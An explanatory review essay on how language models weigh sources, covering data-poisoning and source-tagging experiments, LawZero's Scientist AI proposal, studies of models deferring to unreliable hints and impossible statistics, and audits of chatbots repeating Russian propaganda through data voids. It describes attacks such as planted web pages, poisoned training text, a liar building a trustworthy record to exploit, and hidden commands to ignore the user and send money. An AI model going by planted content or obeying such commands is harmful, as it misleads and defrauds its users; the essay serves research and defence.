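Developers could also keep doubtful text but give it less influence, for example by multiplying each page's penalty by a weight. If 90 scam pages have a weight of 0.1 and 10 official pages have a weight of 1, the scam pages count as only 9 pages, and the model will give the real phone number a probability of about 53% instead of 10%. Someone still has to choose the weights, which brings back the problem of finding a trusted seed.

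Another way is to mark each document with its source and let the model learn which sources to rely on. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model could learn this from ordinary training. They took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced the names with meaningless aliases. Some training documents defined an alias, for example "xyz" as Cleopatra, and others contained questions and answers about xyz.

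Each explanation began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as tags for two imaginary sources. Explanations from the first source always matched the questions and answers, and those from the second never did. The model could therefore predict the answers better by relying on the first source and ignoring the second. In the next stage, it was trained on explanations of new aliases without questions. When the researchers tested it, the model did better on the aliases that the first source had explained. Only the tags showed which source had been reliable, so the model had learned to absorb more from the source that had been accurate before.

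This is the closest thing in these experiments to judging a source by its track record, and the model did it without anyone programming it to. The effect was small. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, grew with model size, and shrank when the first source was right less consistently. The model also absorbed some of the unreliable source's claims.

When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly who an alias referred to, it did better when the alias's explanation carried a new tag than when the explanation came from the reliable source. On that test, the model seems to have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to trust the reliable one. The researchers say they are unsure why.

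Slocum and colleagues later tested whether more realistic signs of reliability had a similar effect. They rewrote their false documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. These changes made no clear difference to how strongly the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

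The two experiments are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained their model on text that repeatedly showed one source to be right and the other wrong. In Slocum and colleagues' training text, the only sign of a source's reliability was how impressive its name sounded, and the thousands of documents all agreed. Together, the experiments suggest that a model can learn to use source labels if its training text shows which sources are accurate, but that a respectable name alone may have little effect.

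Neither experiment put source labels on all of a model's training text. Even if such labeling worked, the model could learn how reliable a source was only on subjects where other text showed whether the source was right. A source that lies selectively, like the supplement website, could therefore still mislead it.

### Recording who said what

LawZero, an AI safety organisation led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a more radical proposal that would separate claims from facts throughout training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true instead of learning to continue text as a person would.

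The first step is to rewrite the training data so that every entry is true. Most text becomes a record that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For instance, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Only direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements could enter as plain facts.

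The system then has to explain why each source said what it did. One explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true. Others might be that the source made a mistake or had something to gain. Training would push the system's probabilities towards those that Bayes' rule gives for all the records together. A user could then ask separately what a source would say and whether that is true.

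In the care home, the system would record as fact only that the care worker said residents like early nights. It would treat her statement as evidence about whether they do. Likewise, if a thousand pages listed the same phone number, the system would record as fact only that they listed it. It could explain the repetition by supposing that the number is right, or that one scammer wrote all the pages.

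Scientist AI would use labels differently from Slocum and colleagues' experiment, where warning labels failed. Their model still had to learn to produce the false sentences under the label. Scientist AI would learn to judge whether a sentence is true, using the label as evidence about where the sentence came from.

So far this is only a proposal, and Bengio and colleagues list what the rewriting step must achieve without giving a finished method. The step is critical because the mathematics assumes that everything recorded as plain fact is true. A forged measurement that got through this step would do much more harm than a forged opinion. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and they recommend checking suspicious entries and allowing for more uncertainty.

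They also assume that the facts will usually be the simplest explanation of what many sources say, and that the system can apply the distinction between claims and facts to subjects where it has seen almost only claims. They acknowledge that both assumptions need testing. What people privately want or believe is a particularly hard case, since the system could only infer it.

The analysis requires training data that no adversary has selected, which is its most important limit for deception. Bengio and colleagues think it would be difficult to steer the system towards a particular result by choosing its training data, but their paper does not cover such attacks. Their main theorem addresses a different danger, that training might produce a system that gives misleading answers of its own accord, and does not guarantee that the system would detect a clever liar.

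The full design would require training a new system from scratch on the rewritten data. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could get earlier evidence by fine-tuning an existing language model on records of who said what, then comparing its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. They do not report having run this experiment.

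## How language models weigh the sources they read

When a model looks something up to answer a question, each document usually comes with a label, such as a web address or an author's name, so the model can take the source into account. It can rarely do this for something it learned in training.

To use the label well, the model has to estimate how reliable the source is and then weigh the source's claims accordingly. A model that fails at either step may repeat a scammer's phone number. Better information about websites would help with the first step but would do little for a model that doesn't use its estimates.

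### Favourite sources

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on pairs of conflicting claims from governments, newspapers, social media users and other individuals. Eleven preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from either kind of individual, and all 13 preferred a claim with a source to one without. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, the same weakness the cruise scam exploited.

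According to *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026), these preferences are especially strong in large models, and different models tend to share them. When the researchers hid the sources' names and showed only credentials, such as a news account's number of followers, some models preferred sources with more followers and others preferred those with fewer. The models therefore don't seem to share a rule about which credentials matter.

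Language models can choose a worse product because it comes from a source they favour, although some preferences, such as for governments over strangers, are often sensible. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models on tasks such as choosing products, hotels and papers to cite. The models chose a favoured site's item about two-thirds of the time even when it met one requirement fewer than a disfavoured site's item. They almost never chose the worse item when the better one came from the favoured site. Adding a favoured site's name alone made models choose an item more often, so a fraudster could gain by imitating such a site.

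Some of this bias came from gaps in the listings, which the models could fill with assumptions about the site. Supplying the missing details reduced the bias, and so did a prompt that warned against such assumptions.

### Knowing a source is reliable and acting on it

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models give more weight to sources that are more reliable. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. After a model answered, they told it that a news site gave a different figure, and asked again. The site's figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three. They used 132 real news sites, with reliability scores that combined several existing ratings, and ran almost 670,000 trials.

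The site's reliability made almost no difference. When two sites made the same claim, every model changed its answer more for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were very small. Presenting the claim as a search result instead of as something the user had said didn't help the two models tested this way.

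Ashkinaze and colleagues then asked the models to rate each site before reconsidering their answers. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' real reliability scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The size of the changes to their answers had a correlation of 0.46 with their ratings. So the models were moderately good at judging news sites, but they followed their judgements only loosely. Even with this prompt, the correlation between a site's real reliability and its effect on the answer was just 0.09.

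The models did better at judging the claims themselves, and newer and larger models did this better than older and smaller ones. GPT-5 was the best of the 13. It kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a site contradicted it, and it tended to change its answer more when the site's figure was closer to the truth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, kept a correct answer only 53% of the time and tended to change its answer more when the site's figure was further from the truth. Newer and larger models were no better at telling reliable sites from unreliable ones.

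Models also used outside claims best on subjects they already knew well. This is a practical version of Meno's problem, because models most need help on the subjects where they are worst at recognising a good answer.

Instructions helped with particular mistakes. Asking a model to check its original answer first made it keep more of its correct answers. Asking it to combine old and new evidence using Bayes' rule made it pay more attention to reliability, but also made it give up more correct answers.

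### Statistics that cannot be right

A reader can't tell from a news site's name whether a particular figure makes sense. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether models notice evidence that is obviously impossible. They showed six models a workplace message thread in which a senior authority, an outside institution, an analyst and a third-party reference each estimated the same quantity. Over more than a million trials, they varied how the analyst supported an estimate and which other sources agreed with it.

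The score measures how far the model's answer moved from the other sources' figure towards the analyst's. Suppose the other sources report that a company keeps about 82% of its customers, and the analyst reports 49%. A model that answers 82% scores 0, and one that answers 49% scores 1. One that answers 55% has moved 27 of the 33 percentage points, so it scores about 0.82.

Sometimes the analyst gave only a bare estimate. In other versions the analyst described a suitable research method, with valid statistics, impossible statistics or none. There were three scenarios, each with its own impossible figure:

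| Scenario | Impossible figure | Why it is impossible | How often models named the flaw when shown the claim alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | A margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 customers | It would take millions of customers | 95–100% |
| Advertising | A 0.003% chance that the result was luck, from a test in 14 regions | The regions can be split in half in only 3,432 ways, so the chance can't be below 0.029% | 0–23% |
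| Disease | A correlation of 0.97 between sewage samples and clinical data | Measurement errors limit it to about 0.75 | 75–97% for five models, 20% for GPT-5.4 |

When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, adding valid statistics to the description of the method made the models rely on the analyst more. Adding impossible statistics instead produced an increase about 74% as large. It should have produced none, and a careful reader might well have trusted the analyst less for reporting them.

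The 74% figure averages three quite different results. In the advertising scenario, the models rarely recognised the flaw even when shown the claim alone, so they mainly lacked the knowledge to discount it. The disease scenario is stronger evidence that models fail to use what they know. Five of the six could usually name the flaw, an impossible correlation, yet the analyst influenced all six more when reporting it than when reporting a valid one.

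The results were more encouraging in the retention scenario, where the flaw was easiest to see. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 gave the analyst about as much influence with the impossible margin of error as with no statistics. Pradhan and Goley would consider this the minimum rational response. The other three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think) only partly discounted the impossible figure.

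When the analyst described an impressive-sounding method that didn't suit the question, the models gave the estimate little more weight than a bare claim.

### Noticing a flaw and trusting the source anyway

Pradhan and Goley could read the written reasoning of five of the models. In the retention scenario, these models flagged the impossible margin of error in only 12% to 29% of cases, although they nearly always detected it when asked to review the claim alone. This suggests that in most cases they never checked it. Even when they flagged the figure, they endorsed the analyst 48% to 77% of the time. In one example, Sonnet flagged the margin as suspicious but still estimated 52–55%, much closer to the analyst's 49% than to the others' 82%.

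Asking the models to think critically made almost no difference, so the researchers gave them a checklist of the exact tests that would expose the impossible figures. With the checklist, Opus's reliance on the analyst fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 also relied less on the analyst in both cases, though GPT-5.4's reliance fell only slightly when the statistics were valid. The checklist made Qwen and OLMo rely more on the analyst in both cases.

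Without the checklist, Opus hardly distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. With it, the difference in reliance was 0.22. That looks somewhat better than the blanket scepticism Pradhan and Goley describe. However, the checklist also made Opus discount sound evidence, and in practice nobody would know in advance which tests to put on it.

Reviewing every claim separately wouldn't solve the problem either. When Pradhan and Goley asked the models to review the statistics in one claim at a time, the models criticised every valid claim too, so a filter that rejected whatever they criticised would reject everything.

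Pradhan and Goley trained probes, like those in the experiments on planted facts, to read the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another, using a score where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When a claim appeared alone, probes distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. When the same claim appeared in the thread, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. Other probes still detected from the thread whether the analyst's method was suitable, with scores of 0.83 and 0.92.

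The researchers also scrambled the model's internal representation of the analyst's message and restored it one layer at a time, to see how the message affected the answer. Valid and impossible statistics had almost the same effect at every layer, which agrees with the probe results. Before these two models begin to reason, their internal representations seem to reflect whether a message reads like good analysis, but not whether its numbers are possible. That information might still be there in a form the probes can't detect, and the researchers didn't examine the internal representations of the other four models.

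### A professor, a friend and a dog

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model changes its answer when a source suggests one without giving evidence. They gave three small models four-option multiple-choice exam questions and added a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". Other hints came from a professor or a friend, and the hinted option could be right or wrong. They repeated each question hundreds of times, with and without the hint, to estimate how often the model chose each option.

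A hint multiplied the odds of the hinted answer by roughly the same factor whether the model had initially given that answer a low or a fairly high probability, as Bayes' rule requires for a report of fixed reliability. Hints from the professor also affected the models more than hints from the dog. On average, the professor's hints multiplied Qwen's odds by about 47, compared with about 11 for the dog's. If Qwen had given an answer a 20% chance, a hint from the dog would typically raise that to about 73%.

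An elevenfold increase would be correct for a source that is right 79% of the time. One charitable explanation is that people who say their dog thinks the answer is C usually think so themselves. To rule out guesses of this kind, Guo and colleagues stated the source's accuracy outright. They told Qwen and Gemma that a predictor was right a certain percentage of the time and otherwise picked one of the three wrong answers at random. The table shows how much its prediction multiplied the odds, on average:

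| Stated accuracy | Correct factor under Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27.1 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54.0 |

Both models moved towards the prediction even when the predictor was only guessing (25% accuracy) or always wrong (0%). Qwen's response to the 95% predictor was almost exactly right. Gemma responded to good and bad predictors in almost the same way, so it gave the bad ones far too much weight and the best one far too little.

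When the professor said that the answer was *not* C, both models became much less likely to choose C. But they failed to work out from a source's low accuracy that they should move away from its answer.

Warnings reduced the hint's influence but did not eliminate it. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still multiplied the odds by about 1.6 in both models, far less than a hint from the dog did. In some of the responses that the researchers examined, a model treated the malicious suggestion as an instruction, while in others it rejected the suggestion because of the stated motive. In another test, the hint appeared in a web page excerpt, with a warning that the excerpt was untrusted. With the warning, the hint had much less influence but still multiplied the odds by 2.7 to 8.

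Guo and colleagues suggest that training may cause this if it rewards models for agreeing with people. They showed that rewarding a tiny artificial model for following hints made it follow a source that gave no information, but they didn't show that such rewards were the cause in Qwen or Gemma. The models in the main experiments were also very small, with about 2 to 3 billion parameters, because repeating every question hundreds of times on a large model would have cost too much. Larger models may respond differently.

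### Using a record of past answers

Models do better when the prompt contains a source's record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log of river forecasts from an invented village. Over 20 weeks, one forecaster was right 18 times and the other 10 times, which is no better than tossing a coin. The models then judged new claims that one of the two had endorsed.

All six models trusted the better forecaster more on new river forecasts, giving a forecast a probability 15 to 41 percentage points higher when it came from him. For comparison, a hearer who started at 50% and added the usual one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to each record would give his forecasts a 36-point advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 38 points, and Qwen3.5-27B, at 41, were close to this, while GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B gave the record only about half as much weight.

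Guan also asked how much a forecaster's record should matter on other subjects. The forecasters offered natural or spiritual explanations for events in the village, such as a fever blamed on the goat pens or on the spirits of a burial ground. Five models favored the better forecaster by 18 to 30 points on natural causes, but by at most 6 on spiritual ones. Llama hardly used the record for either.

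This may be because the models treated spirits as so unlikely that nobody's word could make much difference. Guan tested this by asking the models to answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits, which made the spiritual explanations much more plausible from the start. Four of the five models still gave the record more weight on natural causes, but the difference disappeared for Qwen. The test used only one response per prompt, and it may have changed the model's role as well as its beliefs about the village.

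It makes sense not to treat river forecasts as evidence about ghosts. They may not be much evidence about what causes a fever either, yet GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster about as large an advantage on natural causes as on the river itself. The supplement website could exploit this trust.

The models' trust also depended on how the forecasters explained their predictions. Every model trusted the better forecaster less about natural causes if he said that a river spirit guided him instead of a measuring post. Some reacted similarly when he credited intuition, so the lower trust may have been due to a method nobody could check rather than to the spirit itself.

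In a separate test, Guan attributed grand but meaningless statements to either a scientist or a spiritual leader. People in an earlier study had found the scientist more credible. The models usually preferred the spiritual leader, but mostly switched to the scientist when equally meaningless statements used the vocabulary of physics. They seem to have judged whether the speaker suited the style, and a liar can easily make the two match.

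### Teaching models to consult the record

Guan's forecasts came with little information beyond the source's record. When a source also gives a persuasive argument, a model may judge the argument and overlook the record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, found this in two small models they had trained to answer questions with help from two other AI agents. The models could see five earlier rounds, in which one agent had always been right and the other always wrong.

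The researchers then reversed the agents' behaviour, so that the one with the good record gave the wrong answer. A model that relied on records should have done much worse, but when the agents explained their reasoning, accuracy hardly changed. On maths problems, for example, one model's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1%. Ignoring the record did no harm here, because the arguments were a better guide. But when both agents gave wrong answers, the same model's accuracy fell to 48.7%, so it wasn't checking their arguments very well.

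Zhou and colleagues' solution was to split the task in two:

1. The model sees only the record and writes a summary of how reliable each agent has been.
2. It then sees the new question, the agents' answers and its own summary, and gives a final answer.

They also trained the smaller models with a reward for naming the most reliable agent. When they gave this reward without splitting the task, one model's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 73.0% to 62.2%, because it had learned to guess which agent was reliable from the current answers instead of the record. Hiding the current question during the first step prevented this.

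The hardest test had four agents. One always gave the right answer, and the other three gave wrong answers that looked plausible. These are some of the results on 90 exam questions, when the agents gave answers without explanations:

| Model | Answering alone | With the agents' answers | With their answers and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% |
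| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 85.6% | 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 91.1% | 96.7% |

The larger models improved without any extra training. On a separate set of 40 difficult science questions, Gemini 3 Pro got all of them right with the records and 36 without. Qwen 3-8B, one of the trained models, got only half right with the records, slightly fewer than it got alone. In both sets, a few questions could change the results noticeably.

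When the agents were four ordinary models trying to help, the records made less difference to the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the best agent, Gemini 3 Flash, gave the two Gemini models little new information because its knowledge largely overlapped with theirs.

The records helped so much in the hard test partly because the reliable agent stayed reliable. When Zhou and colleagues made the agent with the good record give a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40%. Because the model now used the record as they had intended, a liar could exploit it by first building a good record, and five rounds were enough to build one.

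## False claims on the live web and what chatbots do with them

In those experiments, researchers chose what the models read. On the live web, a search engine chooses, and anyone can publish a page for it to find. A chatbot that looks something up goes through roughly these steps:

1. It turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages that it has already collected.
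3. The chatbot's software copies text from some of those pages into the prompt, next to the question.
4. The model writes an answer, often with links.

A planted page gets in at the second step if the search engine has collected it and ranks it highly enough. At the third step, the model receives its text alongside text from honest pages. Miller (2026) points out in *AI Manipulation* that planting a page works immediately and without access to the model, unlike placing false text in training data. More than 50 companies now sell "generative engine optimisation", which means making AI systems more likely to find and cite particular pages.

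Miller's main example is the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which poses as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of Russia's Wagner mercenaries, founded it in 2021, and the EU and the US have sanctioned it. It has claimed that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. Miller's team found that AI systems cited its material through 437 links on connected sites, which made one source look like many. The pages were full of statistics and invented attributions, and contained few expressions of doubt.

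Miller also mentions that 98% of the pages let AI crawlers copy unlimited text. That is weaker evidence of a plan because a standard WordPress plugin applies such a setting automatically, as flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG* points out.

### When only the liar has written

A *data void* is a topic that few or no reliable sources have covered, so a search may return mostly unreliable ones. In January 2025, after a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih, Russian state media reported that the attack had killed a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that the name had previously been linked only to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. A search for the instructor would therefore return the lie, and several chatbots repeated it.

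If a chatbot retrieves ten pages on a well-covered subject and one gives a different phone number from the rest, the model can at least detect the disagreement. In a data void, where little has been published on the subject, all ten pages may come from a single liar, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

When an event never happened, the false reports are often the only pages about it until somebody publishes a rebuttal. Journalists write about villages that an army has captured, but hardly anyone writes an article to say that a village was not captured.

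Voids also vary by language. Sadeghi points to tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Russian propaganda in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages, where reliable text is scarcer. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* found Russian state or state-linked media in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and none of the 98 matching answers in English, though this doesn't show that the models used those pages.

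### What the audits tested

Several groups have tested chatbots on known falsehoods, mostly Russian ones. The best-known audit is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), though the models it tested are now old. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false claims from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, about each claim with a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a question designed to produce misinformation.

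A few weeks later, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 with 13 yes-or-no questions. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned famous claims that journalists had already debunked, and five concerned details that appeared only in Pravda stories.

In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice and wrote prompts in English, French and German. They tested five models: Grok 4.20, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and a version of Claude. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had retired GPT-4.1 Mini, which only developers could use, according to his article *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*.

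In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to test the current versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. They asked 30 questions about 15 recent false claims from Russia, China and Iran, as NPR reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. For each claim, one question was neutral and one assumed the claim was true.

The most recent audit, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), covers only Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large. The Index chose claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets have barely covered.

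| Audit | Answers | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 450 | Repeating the false claim, even with a warning | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 416 | Confirming the false claim | 5% |
| Miller and colleagues | 3,000 | Endorsing the claim, repeating it uncritically, or treating the group's reports as a legitimate part of the debate | 17% |
| NPR | 180 | Anything short of a clear and correct rebuttal | About 25% |
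| Global Disinformation Index | 128 per model | Repeating the contested claim, even to rebut it | Claude 70%, Mistral 71% |

In Miller and colleagues' audit, another 31% of answers discussed the topic without telling the user that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate.

### Why the results range from 5% to 71%

Much of the difference comes from what each audit counted. The Index asked whether Russia had taken control of the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude quoted the Russian defence ministry's claim, then added that every report it could find came from Russian state media and that it had found no independent confirmation. That answer repeats the claim, but it would mislead few readers. Mistral sometimes simply answered yes.

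Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. As a share of all 128 answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. These rates are still high but much closer to those of the other audits.

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for counting answers that came with a warning, but there is a case for counting some of them. When NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The warning that Meta AI could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

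The wording of a question also affects how chatbots answer. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested four chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and found that they cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting a pro-Russian view. When NewsGuard asked ten chatbots "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", six repeated the false claim that he had. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, which makes "no" an easier answer.

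A leading question seems to do less harm when good sources are available. NPR asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that is a UNESCO World Heritage Site. Russia had in fact shelled it, and all six corrected the question.

The choice of topics probably explains much of the remaining difference. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, none of the 96 answers about the three famous claims cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers that cited one came from the other ten questions. The Index tested only subjects that mainstream outlets had neglected, so its figures show how the two models behave in data voids but don't measure how often people encounter one.

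None of the audits shows how often ordinary users receive false answers, because researchers chose all the questions. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* uses the Institute's results to estimate that people in the EU receive at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. It multiplies an estimate of all answers about Ukraine by the Institute's overall rate of 18%, but a third of the Institute's questions were requests for pro-Russian material. With the 11% rate for neutral questions, the estimate would be about 308,000, and an answer would still count as influenced because it cites a Russian source. The project also assumed that each person asks about the news only once a month, which lowers the estimate.

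NPR's audit is useful because it compared chatbots with ordinary search. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often than the results themselves. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still gave useful context.

Some differences between chatbots don't come from what they retrieve. The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models on Russian propaganda without web access, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. Claude models ranked highest and Mistral's were in the bottom third, which fits the Index's results. A Claude model marked the answers, although disinformation experts checked its judgement.

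### Missing information or deliberate planting?

According to NewsGuard, Russia is filling the web with text so that AI systems will absorb it, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Pravda sites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of the English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month, so people don't seem to be the main audience. John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents that set out a similar aim.

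Alyukov and colleagues accept that such campaigns exist but found little evidence that they work. They think chatbots cite Pravda mainly because nothing better is available on some subjects. Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a campaign aimed at these data voids would concentrate on obscure topics. Maristany de las Casas found only two Pravda links in 300 answers.

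Alyukov and colleagues have stronger evidence for citations than for false answers. Only 21 answers in their audit confirmed a false claim, and four of those used Pravda links as support. Fourteen of the 21 came from Gemini, which never cited Pravda. The researchers can't rule out that the models were making things up. They consider this unlikely because several chatbots made the same mistakes, but models often share errors, as the panels of AI judges showed.

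There is also reason to discount some of the testimony from both sides. Dougan benefits if people believe his work is effective, and Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. NewsGuard sells AI companies data for blocking propaganda, so it benefits if the threat looks serious.

The two explanations are compatible. A void makes it easy for a false page to reach the model, but somebody still has to write the page. Sadeghi, who works for NewsGuard, describes propagandists filling voids on purpose, and Alyukov and colleagues concede that this could happen. There is good evidence that Russia is trying to influence chatbots, but weak evidence that the sheer volume of its articles changes answers on well-covered subjects.

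Developers should look for ways to block planted pages if those are the main problem, but if the main problem is missing information, good journalism and fact-checks would help more because they give chatbots something else to find.

### Removing 191 sites

The Index tested a way of blocking planted pages by giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. Across 34 matched pairs of answers, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 answers without the list and only one with it.

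The list had no clear effect on whether Claude agreed with the claims. Claude agreed 10 times in one set of answers and 13 times in the other, and the Index says the sample is too small to show a difference. Even if the list had cut agreement by a third, a test of this size would probably have missed it.

Blocking known propaganda sites will probably have a limited effect. Pravda copies its stories from elsewhere, so the same claims remain on other sites. Sadeghi reports that in May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but were repeating the same stories from other propaganda sources. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an article from the Russian state outlet RT that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. New sites also appear faster than anyone can list them.

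Blocking can also remove useful evidence. Claude could warn about Volnoye because it had seen that every report came from Russian state media. If the list had hidden those outlets but left a site that copied them without attribution, Claude might have found one apparently independent report and been less suspicious. Here, labeling each site with its owner might work better than blocking it.

### Fact-checking before acting

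Schlichtkrull (2025), in *Attacks by Content*, argues that AI agents, which act for their users as well as answering questions, should check what they read as human fact-checkers do. Security researchers have mostly worried about hidden commands on web pages, such as an instruction to ignore the user and send money. But a false claim can have the same result. For example, a page might offer airline tickets for £100 and falsely promise to refund 90% of the price after three days. Software that looks for commands will miss this promise because it isn't a command.

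His proposed defence has five steps:

1. Choose which claims to check, based on how much harm a mistake would do and how uncertain the claim is.
2. Search for other evidence, including fact-checks that people have already published. False claims often come back, so an old fact-check can be very useful.
3. Investigate the sources and their reliability.
4. Weigh the evidence and decide whether to believe the claim.
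5. Explain the decision to the user.

Schlichtkrull tested part of this idea on 19 models with 60 fictional scenarios about subjects such as finance, health and charities. Each model had to decide whether to include a misleading document in a summary for its user. He then added a sentence refuting the document, a warning about its source, or both. The table shows how often four of the models passed the document on:

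| Model | No help | Refutation | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

The source warning worked better than the refutation for all 19 models, even though other tests found that a news site's reliability hardly affects how far models believe it. The results may differ because the models in those tests had to judge the site from its name, while Schlichtkrull's warnings spelled out what was wrong with the source.

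The results show how well models can use a correct fact-check, but not whether they can produce one. Schlichtkrull supplied the refutations and warnings himself, and he says the best automated systems judge only 60–65% of real claims correctly. An attacker might also plant false evidence for the fact-checker to find. And because every document in the test was misleading, a model could have scored perfectly by rejecting anything that came with a warning, even though that rule would also reject honest documents with unfair warnings.

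### When there is nothing to check against

Fact-checking is weakest in a data void, where searching for more evidence may only turn up more of the attacker's pages. Schlichtkrull describes a method that preserves the information in honest passages as long as the attacker hasn't written every passage the system retrieves, but in a data void the attacker may have written them all.

Fake charities are his clearest example. After an earthquake, people want to donate immediately, and a fraudster can put up a convincing website before anyone has investigated it. In his test, the models passed on 99.5% of the misleading charity documents when they had no help.

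An agent can sometimes learn from the lack of other reports. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that Russia has captured Volnoye. The defence ministry would certainly announce a real capture, and there is a 30% chance it would announce one if none had happened. The announcement therefore raises the chance of a capture to about 77%. Suppose also that independent monitors report 90% of real captures within two weeks and never report false ones. If two weeks pass without a report from them, the chance falls to 25%. One of Mistral's eight answers about Volnoye used similar reasoning. It said there was no evidence of a capture and noted that the Institute for the Study of War, which tracks the fighting, had not listed the village among recent losses.

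This works only if the agent would have seen an honest report. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from an American think tank, notes that leading newspapers often block AI crawlers or charge for access, while state media are free. If the agent would have seen an independent report of a real capture only half the time, silence would leave a chance of a little over 60% that the capture was real. Silence would be even weaker evidence about an event too small for anyone to monitor, such as a change to the bedtime in one care home.

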